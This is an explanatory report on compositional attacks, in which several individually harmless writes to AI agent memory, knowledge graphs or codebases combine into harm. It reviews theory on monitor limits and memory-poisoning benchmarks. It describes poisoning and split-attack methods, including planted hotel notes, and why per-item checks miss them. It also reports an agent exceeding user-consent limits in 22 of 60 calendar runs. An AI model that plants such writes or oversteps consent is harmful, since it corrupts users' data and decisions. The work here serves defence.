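# Attacks That Become Harmful Only Across Several Individually Harmless Writes

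## What counts as a write, and how harmless writes combine

A compositional attack on stored information consists of several additions that each look acceptable and do harm only together. The attacker makes them separately, sometimes months apart, and a checker who reviews them one at a time finds nothing wrong. People have long used the same trick to stay under approval limits, by splitting a large payment into small ones. It has drawn new research because AI agents now keep notes for themselves, answer questions from databases that other software assembled, and write and review code.

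This report covers three kinds of store. Agent memory holds the notes that an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks) saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. A knowledge graph holds facts as links between pairs of things. A codebase holds a program's source files and their history. A *write* is any addition or change to one of these stores that later work relies on, such as a saved note, a new fact or a code change. Most checks on writes are *per-item reviews*, which accept or reject each write by itself.

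### From a write to its effect

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as a store plus two functions. One turns whatever the agent is working on into an update to the store, and the other returns some of the stored entries in response to a query. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memories, runs the two in a cycle. Before a session starts, the memory system retrieves entries relevant to the new task and gives them to the model with the user's request. After the agent does the task and the session ends, the memory system extracts, rewrites or merges what happened and saves the result for next time.

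An agent can save a note to memory without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues list four routes into memory: an explicit instruction to remember something, a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, automatic summarising when a session ends or grows too long, and the agent's own decision to turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three, the model's reasoning determines what the note contains, and its input includes web pages, emails and documents from strangers.

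Dash and colleagues find that agents typically have no validation step between deciding to write an entry and storing it. Where a filter exists, it reads little beyond the candidate entry. The write-time filters that Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested in *MemPoison* could also use a source label and either the surrounding conversation or a summary of existing memory, but never the future request that would retrieve the entry. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that every entry should trace to an authenticated source with permission to write it. This rule still checks entries one at a time, and the survey notes that entries that pass individually can conflict when they are retrieved together.

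What counts as one item also depends on the store. Gao and colleagues compare a memory that keeps each note whole, one that splits notes into sentence-sized facts, and one that keeps the raw notes alongside summaries of them. So a single note can become several entries, and several notes can feed one summary. Their agents received only three entries per request, so planted fragments could combine only if they were retrieved together.

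Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that serves Wikipedia and its sister projects, stores facts as triples of a thing, a property and a value, where the value may be another thing. It receives about ten edits a second, according to Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, and the people who patrol it for vandalism can't read them all. The paper proposes a classifier that estimates the probability that someone will revert each edit, using the edit's content and details such as the age of the editor's account. Patrollers can then start with the highest-scoring edits. This is per-item review at a large scale. A single bad edit can have a direct effect outside Wikidata without combining with any others. In 2017 a vandal changed the entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got "Despacito".

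Other graphs have no human editors. *SHREK* (Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi, 2026), a system that finds evidence for answering questions, has a language model read a collection of texts and extract the triples, each with a pointer to its source passage. A write here is the arrival of a document. To answer a question, the software finds the names in it, locates them in the graph and follows the links outward. In the paper's example, the question is which symphony collaborated with the band that composed "Seek and Destroy". One passage connects the song to Metallica and another connects Metallica to the San Francisco Symphony, and neither answers the question alone. The second passage shares almost no words with the question, so a program that scores passages one at a time would rank it low. *SHREK* therefore scores the two as a pair. Answering from a graph means judging facts in combination, but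 review on entry judges them singly, and compositional attacks exploit that difference.

Codebases have the most elaborate process of the three for accepting changes. Programmers record their changes as commits and submit them in a pull request, which others review before someone merges it. SLSA's *Source*, part of a security standard for software supply chains, calls each resulting snapshot a revision. A branch is a name that moves to each new revision, while a tag stays on one, such as the revision that becomes version 1.2.3. Most users get a change only when they install a release that contains it, which may be long after the review.

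At its highest level, SLSA requires two trusted persons, one of whom may be the author, to agree to each change on a protected branch. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that repositories can require a set number of approvals before anyone can merge. They can also require automated checks to pass. Under an optional setting described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, approvals can lapse if the common starting point of the proposal and the main branch brings in new changes after the review, and someone then has to approve the work again. This accounts for how a change's effect depends on the code around it, but the rule stops applying at the merge. A later pull request can therefore alter the effect of an earlier one without anyone having to review the earlier one again.

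### The leave-one-out test

"Harmless alone, harmful together" is loose enough to cover almost anything. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, a benchmark of attacks that each span several pull requests, give a definition that a computer can check. They treat a codebase as a sequence of states. It starts at $S_0$, and merging pull request $P_i$ produces the next state:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \oplus P_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

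Of the $k$ pull requests, $m$ carry pieces of the attack, with $m \geq 2$. The others are ordinary work and may fall anywhere in between. Two yes-or-no tests apply to every state. $F(S) = 1$ means that the software still works, and $O(S) = 1$ means that the attack succeeds. (The second test is an exploit that the researchers actually run, so nobody's opinion of the code enters into it.) Write $i_m$ for the position of the last piece, and $S_k^{-j}$ for the final state rebuilt without piece $j$ but with everything else in place. The pieces form a compositional attack if

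$$F(S_i) = 1 \quad \text{for all } i = 0, \dots, k$$

$$O(S_i) = 0 \quad \text{for all } i < i_m, \qquad O(S_k) = 1$$

$$F(S_k^{-j}) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ O(S_k^{-j}) = 0 \quad \text{for all } j = 1, \dots, m$$

The final state breaks a rule, no state breaks one before the last piece is added, and removing any one piece removes the harm. The software also has to keep working throughout. Without that requirement the test would be worthless, because deleting a piece the program needs to run would stop any attack, even if that piece played no part in the harm. Wang and colleagues therefore do not count a failed build as evidence that a piece was necessary.

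In a hypothetical company, interns prepare payments, a manager countersigns each one, and only the finance office can edit the supplier list. Company rules forbid anyone from paying themselves company money without a second person's agreement. Change A lets interns edit the supplier list, because addresses go out of date and updating them is tedious. Change B lets the company pay listed suppliers without a second signature, because small firms have complained about late payment.

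| Changes in force | Interns can edit the list | Listed suppliers need a second signature | An intern can pay themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | yes | no |
| A only | yes | yes | no |
| B only | no | no | no |
| A and B | yes | no | yes |

Suppose A comes first. The company moves through the first, second and fourth rows, and only the fourth breaks the rule. Leaving A out of the final state gives the third row, and leaving B out gives the second, so removing either write removes the vulnerability. Suppliers get paid in all four rows, which meets the requirement that things keep working. The pair therefore passes, and would in the other order too.

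A third change that only redesigned the payment form would not count as a piece, because the intern could still collect with the old form. If B had abolished the second signature for every payment, whether or not the supplier was listed, B would have broken the rule by itself and A would have been unnecessary.

The test applies regardless of intent. Two managers who have never met could make changes A and B in good faith and create the same hole. The combination is an attack only if someone planned it. A monitor that looks for dangerous combinations will therefore also find accidents, which the company presumably wants to know about.

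The example also shows when per-item review could catch the attack. A reviewer of A has nothing to find, because B does not exist yet. A reviewer of B has a better chance, because A is already in force and asking "who can edit this list?" would expose the problem. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the reviewer likewise receives each pull request together with the current repository, so all the evidence is available by the time the last piece arrives. That may be part of why splitting an attack, by itself, barely changed how often AI reviewers caught it in their tests. A filter that receives one candidate note, or a classifier that receives one Wikidata edit, has much less information, so the last piece can look as innocent as the first.

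One of the benchmark's cases follows the same pattern as the supplier story. It involves a "trust this browser" feature, which lets returning users skip a login step. One change loosened how the site recognises a trusted browser, and the other extended how long it accepts one. With both changes in place, a stolen browser cookie still worked after the owner reset the password.

The test carries over to the other two stores if $S$ stands for the notes or facts in the store and $O$ for a forbidden action or a wrong answer. It is less exact there, because a language model may act on the same notes in one run and ignore them in the next, so $O$ becomes a frequency over many requests. Published work on agents also tends to use weaker versions of the test, so two papers on "compositional attacks" can measure rather different things. When Gao and colleagues measure the effect of a compositional attack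 on memory, they remove all of its fragments at once, which shows that the fragments together caused the harm but not that each one was needed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, a defence that tracks permissions and the origin of data, call an attack compositional when ordinary-looking actions combine into a prohibited effect, and they state explicitly that not every step has to evade every review. Their steps include reading a file or sending a message, which are not writes.

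### Two patterns that are not compositional

Much of the literature on "delayed", "sleeper" or "long-horizon" attacks covers attacks that don't depend on combining writes, most often *dormant attacks*, in which one write does nothing until a later situation brings it into use. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls its attack delayed, but the attack is a single fabricated memory about the user that surfaces in a later conversation. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker inserts text once during a long series of sessions, and everything afterwards is normal work. Dash and colleagues present it as an advantage of memory poisoning that it takes only one successful write, whereas an ordinary prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) has to be present every time. Even *MemPoison*, which explicitly separates direct, compositional and dormant attacks,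 has 621 dormant cases out of 1,227 and only 253 compositional ones.

A dormant attack fails the leave-one-out test because it has only one piece and the test requires at least two. This difference matters for detection. Gao and colleagues treat both kinds of attack as blind spots of write-time checking, and in both the harm does come later. But a dormant attack is already complete in the entry on the day the agent saves it. A reviewer lacks only the situation that will trigger it, and may not need that. A fabricated memory about a user, for example, is already false when the agent stores it, and a reliable record of where it came from (its *provenance*) could show that the user never said any such thing. Change A in the supplier example gives a reviewer nothing similar to find, because it is exactly what it appears to be.

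The other pattern is a long harmless record followed by one harmful item. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an early draft of the supply-chain standard, gives the example of a popular browser-style extension whose author sells it to a new owner, who then adds code that secretly mines bitcoin on users' machines. The years of good releases before that brought in the users and the trust, but they are not technically pieces of the attack, because the mining code would still work if any one of the earlier improvements were deleted. The mining code is harmful alone, and a reviewer who ignored reputation could reject it on its content. The draft puts the problem outside the standard's scope and suggests only that regular auditing of open code may discourage it.

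Some attacks fit more than one of these categories. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence based on the ancestry of memory entries, describes an attack in which the attacker only plants pieces in outside sources. During ordinary retrieval and summarising, the agent combines them and saves the result as a new note. The attack looks compositional at first but ends in a single harmful entry, which may then lie dormant. A per-item reviewer has one real opportunity to catch it, when the agent saves the note. A check on authorship alone would let the note through because the agent did write it.

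## What theory says a checker with little memory cannot see

A filter whose only input is the current write can't stop a compositional attack without also rejecting harmless writes. Suppose writes *a* and *b* are each harmless alone but harmful together. If the filter accepts each one alone, it also accepts *b* after *a*, because its input is still just *b*. To block the pair, it has to reject *a* or *b* every time, even when the other is absent. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves this for an AI agent whose actions are checked against a fixed list of permitted ones, and the argument works for any number of pieces.

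In the supplier example, such a filter would have to forbid either change A (interns may edit the supplier list) or change B (payments to listed suppliers need no second signature) at every company. Forbidding A would leave addresses out of date even at companies that require two signatures on every payment, and forbidding B would make small firms wait for a second signature even if only their finance office can edit the list.

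Rejecting changes at random doesn't help much. If the filter rejects A with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, independently, both get through with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. With $p = q$, lowering that to 5% means rejecting each change about 78% of the time, no matter who proposes it or why. An attacker who can resubmit rejected changes is more likely to get both through.

The argument depends on the filter having no other input, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who receives change B together with the current rulebook. But extra information about a single write isn't always the right kind. *SMSR* (2026), a defence for agent memory, proves that a fixed filter judging retrieved entries by content alone can't guarantee to keep out an attacker with unlimited attempts, and concludes that the system must record provenance when it saves an entry. Provenance would expose a forged note, but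 not changes A and B if they were proposed by two employees authorised to do so.

### Monitors that keep a record

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the limits of monitors that keep a record. These monitors follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. They have no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

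Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if each run of the program can be judged without comparing it with other runs, and any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, after which nothing can repair it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. An example is "No message leaves after the program has read a file." The rule "Every customer who pays eventually gets served" is not a safety property, because a customer who is still waiting could always be served later.

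Schneider used *security automata* to write such rules down. A security automaton has a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and possible step. If the table has no entry for a step from the current state, the monitor refuses that step. The automaton for the file rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, which has no entry for sending. A program can therefore send only before it has read a file.

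The supplier rule needs three states:

| Current state | Change A arrives | Change B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither in force | accept; A is now in force | accept; B is now in force |
| A in force | accept; no change | refuse |
| B in force | refuse | accept; no change |

This monitor accepts either change alone and refuses whichever comes second, which no single-item filter can do. Compositional attacks in general meet Schneider's second condition, because under the leave-one-out test the store becomes harmful at a definite moment, when the last piece arrives. A monitor with a good enough record could refuse that piece if it also had a test for harm, which defenders usually lack. The *PRWeaver* researchers could test for harm by running their exploits, because they had written them.

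Schneider gives two warnings that apply to stores. The first is that a rule against sending is only as good as its definition of "send", because a large system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find. Likewise, an intern might gain access to the supplier list by joining the finance office's user group, and the table above has no column for that. The second is that a stricter rule also blocks what the original rule was meant to block, but it forbids harmless runs too. Banning change A outright is such a rule, and the strictest possible rule lets nothing run.

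Even a checker with a complete record of a run cannot enforce rules that fail Schneider's first condition. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but whose choice of slots must not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential interview at the same time and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so neither offer is wrong by itself, but the difference between them leaks information about why the user is busy. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violations of this kind. The designer has to compare runs, audit offline with samples from different situations, or accept false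 alarms.

They also tried the example on nine language models. When the models judged single steps, eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it three times, hardly more often than it blocked a harmless version. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17. The researchers supplied the right pair of runs, but a monitor in use would have to find or generate the second one.

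A compositional attack on a store can exist in a single run, since one history contains the harmful state. But finding out whether some notes change an agent's behaviour can require running the agent with and without them. Pandey and colleagues prove that even such comparisons give only statistical evidence when the agent behaves partly at random.

### How much a monitor has to remember

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranked monitors by the information they keep. The lowest-ranked monitors have no memory and do pure per-item review, so they always give the same event the same answer. The highest-ranked monitors keep the whole history in order. Fong focused mainly on a type in between, which records the set of events it has allowed but not their order or how often each occurred.

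He gives a small example of what this monitor misses. Suppose a rule permits four steps in only two orders, *a-b-c-d* and *b-a-d-c*, and also permits a run to stop early. After the first two steps, the record is {*a*, *b*} in both cases. The monitor has to allow *c* next because the first order continues with *c*, and *d* next because the second continues with *d*. It therefore also allows *a-b-d-c*, which the rule forbids.

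The supplier rule doesn't depend on order, so a set is enough until the company repeals something. If the company adopts A and then repeals it, the record holds two events, "adopt A" and "repeal A". If it then adopts A again, the record holds the same two. B is harmless in the first case and harmful in the second, but this monitor can't distinguish them. Fong also studied monitors that erase entries by a fixed rule. One that deletes "adopt A" when the company repeals A would solve this problem, but he proved that no erasing rule makes such a monitor as capable as one with the full history. Agent memory systems constantly rewrite and merge notes, so a monitor for them needs to track what the store contains now as well as what was written to it.

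The amount of storage is rarely the problem. If there were 10,000 possible first pieces, each with its own known partner, a monitor could record which are present using one bit each, or 1.25 kilobytes in total. Schneider likewise expected practical rules to need only modest storage. A short window is a much more serious restriction. A monitor that keeps only the last 100 writes cannot match a new write with a piece that arrived 101 writes ago, however much it stores about each write. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current runtime monitors for agents give guarantees for only one step or a short stretch of steps.

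### Combinations that someone has named in advance

Financial firms provide an example of a working rule based on history. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a market analyst who advises companies and must not advise one while holding inside information about a competitor. The firm sorts its files by company and groups competing companies into conflict of interest classes. A new analyst may open any company's files, but the system then refuses them the files of every other company in the same class.

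Suppose the firm has files on a bank and two oil companies. An analyst who opens Oil Company A's files can still open the bank's, but not Oil Company B's. If they had opened Oil Company B's files first, the system would refuse them Oil Company A's. The analyst can start with any file, and each later decision depends only on what they have already opened. The system records who has opened what in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. Fong showed that the system can enforce this rule without knowing the order in which the files were opened.

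A fixed list of permissions can't replace a record of which files someone has opened. Brewer and Nash imagine that an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over the analyst's work on one of the companies. Whether that is safe depends on which files the colleague has already opened, and a list of the files they are allowed to open doesn't show this.

The policy works because someone has declared the dangerous combinations beforehand. The declaration is short, since giving five car makers the same label forbids all ten pairs. The monitor doesn't have to read the companies' files or infer which companies compete.

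Even so, the simple rule has a gap. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and the bank, and another has access to Oil Company B and the bank. If the first copies oil data into the bank's files, the second can read it there, although neither has broken the rule. Brewer and Nash close the gap with a second rule, which lets users write to a company's files only if they can't read identifiable information about any other company. But Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that this rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Brewer and Nash also insist that the access record must follow the person and not the program, because otherwise anyone could get around the rules by opening a second program. A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account has the same weakness if one attacker controls several accounts.

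Recent systems apply declared rules to AI agents. *Tether* (2026) can enforce a modern form of Schneider's file rule, which blocks network access after an agent reads a sensitive file. It also passes labels from a source to whatever the agent derives from it. Some rules use a running total instead of a list of combinations. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but too many together exceeded the user's consent. The agent exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs, and in 20 of 60 when a guard checked each action against the task's purpose. A guard that counted the total prevented all such failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs, but its designers already knew the limit. *Sapien* (2026), another system for enforcing such rules, acknowledges that some requirements are hard to state exactly, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

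### Whether permitted steps can ever lead to harm

Without a declared list, a reviewer might try to work out whether any series of acceptable changes could later turn the change under review into a security hole. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general method can answer questions of this kind.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. (Change A would add "edit" to the cell in the interns' row and the supplier list's column.) The question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't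 have it before.

The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation. Harrison and colleagues build a table that imitates one. Each square of the tape becomes a user, the symbol on it becomes a right, and each move of the machine becomes a command. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no algorithm can tell for every protection system whether a right will leak. They add that there is a single system for which no algorithm can give the answer for every starting table.

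Several restricted cases are decidable:

- **One operation per command.** If each command makes only one change to the table, an algorithm exists. Harrison and colleagues consider this case too limited to describe interesting systems. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in their analysis of how hard the case is, which had wrongly ignored deletions, and repaired the proof without changing the result.
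- **No creation of users or objects.** The table then has a fixed size, so the question is decidable. But the general problem is among the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time. Real computers are finite, and this alone doesn't make the question practical.
- **A specially designed system.** *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, cites a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, in which an algorithm decides the question in time proportional to the system's size.

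*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds a similar boundary for rules written for AI agents. If a rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything. An algorithm can always tell if the counters only rise, the rules compare them with fixed limits, and the language meets some further restrictions. This smaller language still covers spending caps, quotas and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

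Harrison and colleagues' theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, and they say it shouldn't discourage people who verify operating systems. It also doesn't stop a reviewer from answering an easier question, such as whether an intern could pay themselves once change B is in force.

### The number of combinations

That easier question still assumes the reviewer knows which harm to test for. A monitor that doesn't know has to search the store for writes that might fit together. A store of $n$ entries contains

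$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \text{ pairs} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} \text{ triples.}$$

Wikidata receives 10,000 entries in about 17 minutes, and these form 49,995,000 pairs and 166,616,670,000 triples. The table shows how long a single computer making one comparison at a time would take to check them at two assumed speeds, and how many false alarms it would raise at an assumed rate of one in a million.

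| | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 50 million | 167 billion |
| Time at a millisecond each | 14 hours | 5.3 years |
| Time at a second each | 1.6 years | 5,300 years |
| False alarms | 50 | 167,000 |

If a language model has to read the entries, a second per check is more realistic than a millisecond. More computers would shorten the wait but would not reduce the number of false alarms, and one in a million is already an optimistic rate. Checking writes as they arrive spreads out the work. Each new entry then forms a manageable 10,000 pairs with the existing ones, but it also forms 50 million new triples.

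An attack may have more than three pieces, and a cleverer search doesn't remove the problem in general. Harrison and colleagues show that finding a leak can be as hard as finding a group of $k$ people in a network who all know one another. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of other hard problems. Particular cases can be much easier. Pandey and colleagues used a solver to look for forbidden sequences in a small model with 11 possible actions. Listing all the sequences of seven steps took 118 seconds, while finding one shortest example took less than a tenth of a second, even at twelve steps. But their model had an exact rule for what counted as a violation, and a store of notes in ordinary English has no such rule.

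A monitor therefore has to choose which entries to compare. If it sorts 10,000 entries into 100 equal groups and looks only within each group, it has 495,000 pairs to check, about 1% of the total, and 16 million triples, about 0.01%. It might group writes by the file they alter, the person they mention or their author, or it might cluster entries with similar wording. With any of these methods, it never compares pieces of an attack that fall in different groups. Changes A and B would both fall under "supplier list", but grouping by the reason given would separate them, because one is about old addresses and the other about late payments.

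### Fallible monitors

These proofs concern what is possible in the worst case. They don't estimate how often attackers split their writes or how many split attacks an imperfect monitor would catch. Even if no monitor can enforce a rule perfectly, a decent one may enforce it most of the time.

Ray describes a trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions for a monitor that makes mistakes. A curve shows the best trade-offs possible with a given set of information, and no combination of judges or layers of software can do better without more information. The curve's position has to be measured. Ray tested 23 AI judges on short instructions without context, and every one had to block everything to hold its estimated miss rate to 5%. Judges that received the surrounding history might do much better, since on Ray's account more information can only improve the curve or leave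 it unchanged.

How often the harm occurs also depends on the agent. On the calendar task where one model overstepped in 22 of 60 runs, Pandey and colleagues found that a second model, Gemma-4, never did, though it had no protection either.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports detection rates for a monitor that tracks the accumulated consequences of an agent's actions. The monitor caught 38 of 40 violations visible in a single step (95.0%) and 69 of 80 that built up over several steps (86.2%). The cumulative violations were harder to catch, as one might expect, but the theory does not predict the size of the gap. The test cases were scripted variants of a few templates in email, cloud documents and purchasing, so the gap could easily be different for attacks that the monitor's designers hadn't thought of.

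## Experiments on AI agents' memories

Gao and colleagues built *MemPoison* to measure how often imperfect checks fail to protect agent memory. It tests the same agents and defences against attacks that use one harmful record, several plausible records (the compositional kind) or one dormant record.

Suppose a travel assistant has correctly recorded that the user stays at the Station Hotel when in Leeds, and an attacker wants it to book the Grand instead. The attacker could add one harmful record, that the user has switched to the Grand. Or the attacker could add two plausible records, that the user's employer pays only for partner hotels and that the Grand is its only partner in Leeds. The attacker could also add a dormant record, that the user stays at the Grand for conferences, which wouldn't affect bookings until the user had a conference to attend.

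The compositional cases were the hardest to make. The researchers generated 12,760 candidates and filtered them to 2,575. Human reviewers then checked each one, rejecting 1,007 and marking 726 for major repairs. Most of the repairs were to compositional cases, because notes that looked plausible individually often failed to cause the intended harm together. The final set of 1,227 includes 353 cases with one harmful record and 253 compositional ones. The success rates therefore apply to attacks that passed this screening, and a hastily assembled compositional attack would probably succeed less often.

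Each case runs twice, once with only genuine notes in memory and once with planted notes added. In each run, the agent gets an ordinary request, and a program compares the words of its answer with the correct answer and with the one the attacker wanted. The corruption rate is the share of answers that match the attacker's. To check the program, two people labelled 800 answers. The program counted as corrupted all 193 answers that both people called corrupted, but also 63 that both called ambiguous, so the corruption rates may be somewhat too high.

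With only genuine notes, the ten models gave the correct answer 94% of the time. With planted notes and no defence, the corruption rate was 45% for one harmful record, 52% for several plausible records and 77% for a dormant one. Many cases are rewordings of the same scenario, and when Gao and colleagues gave each family of scenarios equal weight, the first two rates were almost the same, at 51% and 52%, while the rate for dormant attacks was 79%.

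The type of memory store mattered less than the type of attack. Across all three attacks, corruption was 68% in the store that keeps notes whole, 63% in the one that adds summaries, and 57% in the one that splits notes into separate facts.

### What the defences stopped

*The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of agent-memory defences in ordinary use, sorts these defences by whether they act when the agent writes a note, when it reads one back, or just before a note affects a decision. *MemPoison* covers the first two stages. The table gives corruption rates for five of its defences, in percent, averaged over the models and stores.

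| Defence | One harmful record | Several plausible records | One dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 52 | 77 |
| Consistency check at writing | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12 | 22 | 19 |
| Novelty filter at writing | 41 | 20 | 54 |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 44 | 17 | 72 |
| Consistency, novelty and source weighting combined | 4 | 12 | 14 |

The consistency check compares a new note with trusted notes already in memory. It adds up points for shared words, for conflicting details such as a different email address, and for words that signal a change, and rejects the note if the total is too high. The judge is Qwen3-8B, a small language model that uses a shortened summary of the existing memory. The novelty filter rejects notes with too many words or addresses that the trusted notes don't contain. Source weighting lowers the ranking of notes from less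 trusted sources when the agent searches for relevant ones, but doesn't reject any notes.

Filters that flag only statistically unusual text did badly. A basic version left 59% of answers corrupted overall and cut the share of correct answers on clean tasks to 61%. Genuine technical notes are full of web addresses and configuration values, which are statistically unusual, while the planted notes are in fluent English.

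The other defences left accuracy on clean tasks at about 93% or 94%, but this is a poor measure of how much useful learning they block. The clean tasks depend on background notes, which the consistency and novelty filters admit automatically, and not on anything the agent learns later. As an extreme case, Gao and colleagues tested a control that refuses every new note. It held corruption to 3.7%, but agents got only 2.2% of answers right when a task depended on a genuine update.

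### Whether the blind spot is structural

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks that run when an agent writes to memory have "structural blind spots" for compositional and dormant attacks. Their results for compositional attacks support part of this conclusion. The consistency check left 44% of the original corruption in place for compositional attacks, compared with 11% for single harmful records. The judge left 43% and 27%, respectively. The gap remains when each family of scenarios has equal weight.

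The case is weaker for dormant attacks. The judge cut their success by 75%, about as much as the 73% cut for single harmful records. More dormant attacks than single harmful records got past the judge, mainly because more of them worked without it. This fits the earlier point that a dormant attack is already complete when the agent saves it, so a judge that reads the note can detect it.

Checks made when a record is written can help even against compositional attacks, so "structural" is too strong if it means they can't. Both the check and the judge stopped more than half of the compositional attacks that would otherwise have worked. The novelty filter cut the success rate of compositional attacks from 52% to 20%, but that of single harmful records only from 45% to 41%.

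One reason may be that an attack with several pieces gives a filter several chances to stop it. The researchers set the filters' adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless notes in a separate sample. A filter that rejected 15% of notes at random would stop 15% of attacks with one piece, 28% with two and 39% with three. The consistency check and the judge each cut compositional corruption by about 57%, which is better than chance, but part of that reduction may come from their false-alarm rate.

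Unlike the single-item filter in the impossibility proof, these filters could also compare a new note with existing memory, so their failures show the limits of particular, fairly crude checks. A stronger judge that could read the whole memory might predict what a new hotel note would lead the assistant to do, given the notes it already has. None of the defences tested compared retrieved notes with one another, as consensus checks on memory do.

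Single harmful records can also pass a check. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plainly worded false statements, such as a wrong count of the user's Spotify playlists, in a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. The system screens the text of each new note in four stages. In a separate test it caught 83% of hidden instructions, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. Although these made up only 1.2% of the stored material, accuracy on questions about the user fell from 85% to 30%.

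The false statements passed the screening because it could not tell them from true ones by their wording, not because the harm was split across several notes. *MemPoison*'s consistency check might have caught some of them, since the memory also held the true answers. The single harmful records in *MemPoison* directly overwrite something in memory, so the contradiction is obvious. Part of the difference between 5% and 23% may therefore come from how openly a note contradicts the existing ones, rather than from the number of notes.

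### Pieces that the agent never retrieves together

Many compositional attacks failed because the agents retrieved only three notes per request and often missed a piece, not because of a filter. Averaged over the defences applied when notes are written, in 38.6% of compositional cases every piece entered memory but the agent did not retrieve them all for the targeted request. When the agent did retrieve all the pieces together, they pushed its answer towards the attacker's intended one in 83.6% of cases.

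The number of retrieved notes therefore matters more for compositional attacks than for the others. When Gao and colleagues varied this number in a test without defences, compositional corruption rose steeply from about two notes upwards, while accuracy on clean tasks stayed roughly level once the agent retrieved at least one note. An agent that retrieves more notes to be thorough is also more likely to retrieve the pieces of an attack together.

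Some products load all their saved notes instead of selecting among them. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as giving the model every stored memory, and Dash and colleagues report that the agent Hermes loads its saved memory at the start of each session. In such a system, the pieces of an attack would always reach the model together, but this would also put all the evidence a checker needs to find them in one place.

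A larger memory had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues repeated part of the test on Mem0, a widely used memory system, with 50, 200 and 500 older notes stored. They found relevant notes using either dense search, which looks for similar meaning, or hybrid search, which also counts shared words. The table gives corruption rates for GPT-5, in percent.

| Search method and older notes | One harmful record | Several plausible records | One dormant record |
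|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 50 | 21 | 38 | 51 |
| Dense, 500 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Hybrid, 50 | 53 | 64 | 78 |
| Hybrid, 500 | 33 | 41 | 50 |

With dense search, increasing the number of older notes from 50 to 500 cut the success of compositional attacks by 79%, compared with 43% for single harmful records and 36% for dormant ones. Compositional attacks fell from the middle of the table to last place. One would expect this if every piece had to be among the three retrieved notes. For example, if each of two pieces had an independent 60% chance of retrieval, both would be retrieved 36% of the time, and halving each chance would cut that to 9%.

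The same store with hybrid search still had a compositional corruption rate of 41%, five times as high. The choice of search method therefore affects security, though the people making it probably don't realize this. Most of the older notes were about unrelated subjects, so a real memory with many notes on related subjects, such as hotels in Leeds, might dilute the attack differently.

Source weighting also relies on the agent receiving only the top three notes. It multiplies each note's relevance score by a trust factor, which is 1.0 for background notes, 0.7 for what the user says, 0.4 for results from tools and 0.3 for messages from other agents. For example, the score of a note planted through a web page falls from 0.8 to 0.32, below a background note that scores 0.35. A single harmful record that drops from first place to third still reaches the agent, but an attack split across two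 notes fails if either one drops to fourth. That probably explains why source weighting cut compositional corruption from 52% to 17% and barely affected the other two kinds.

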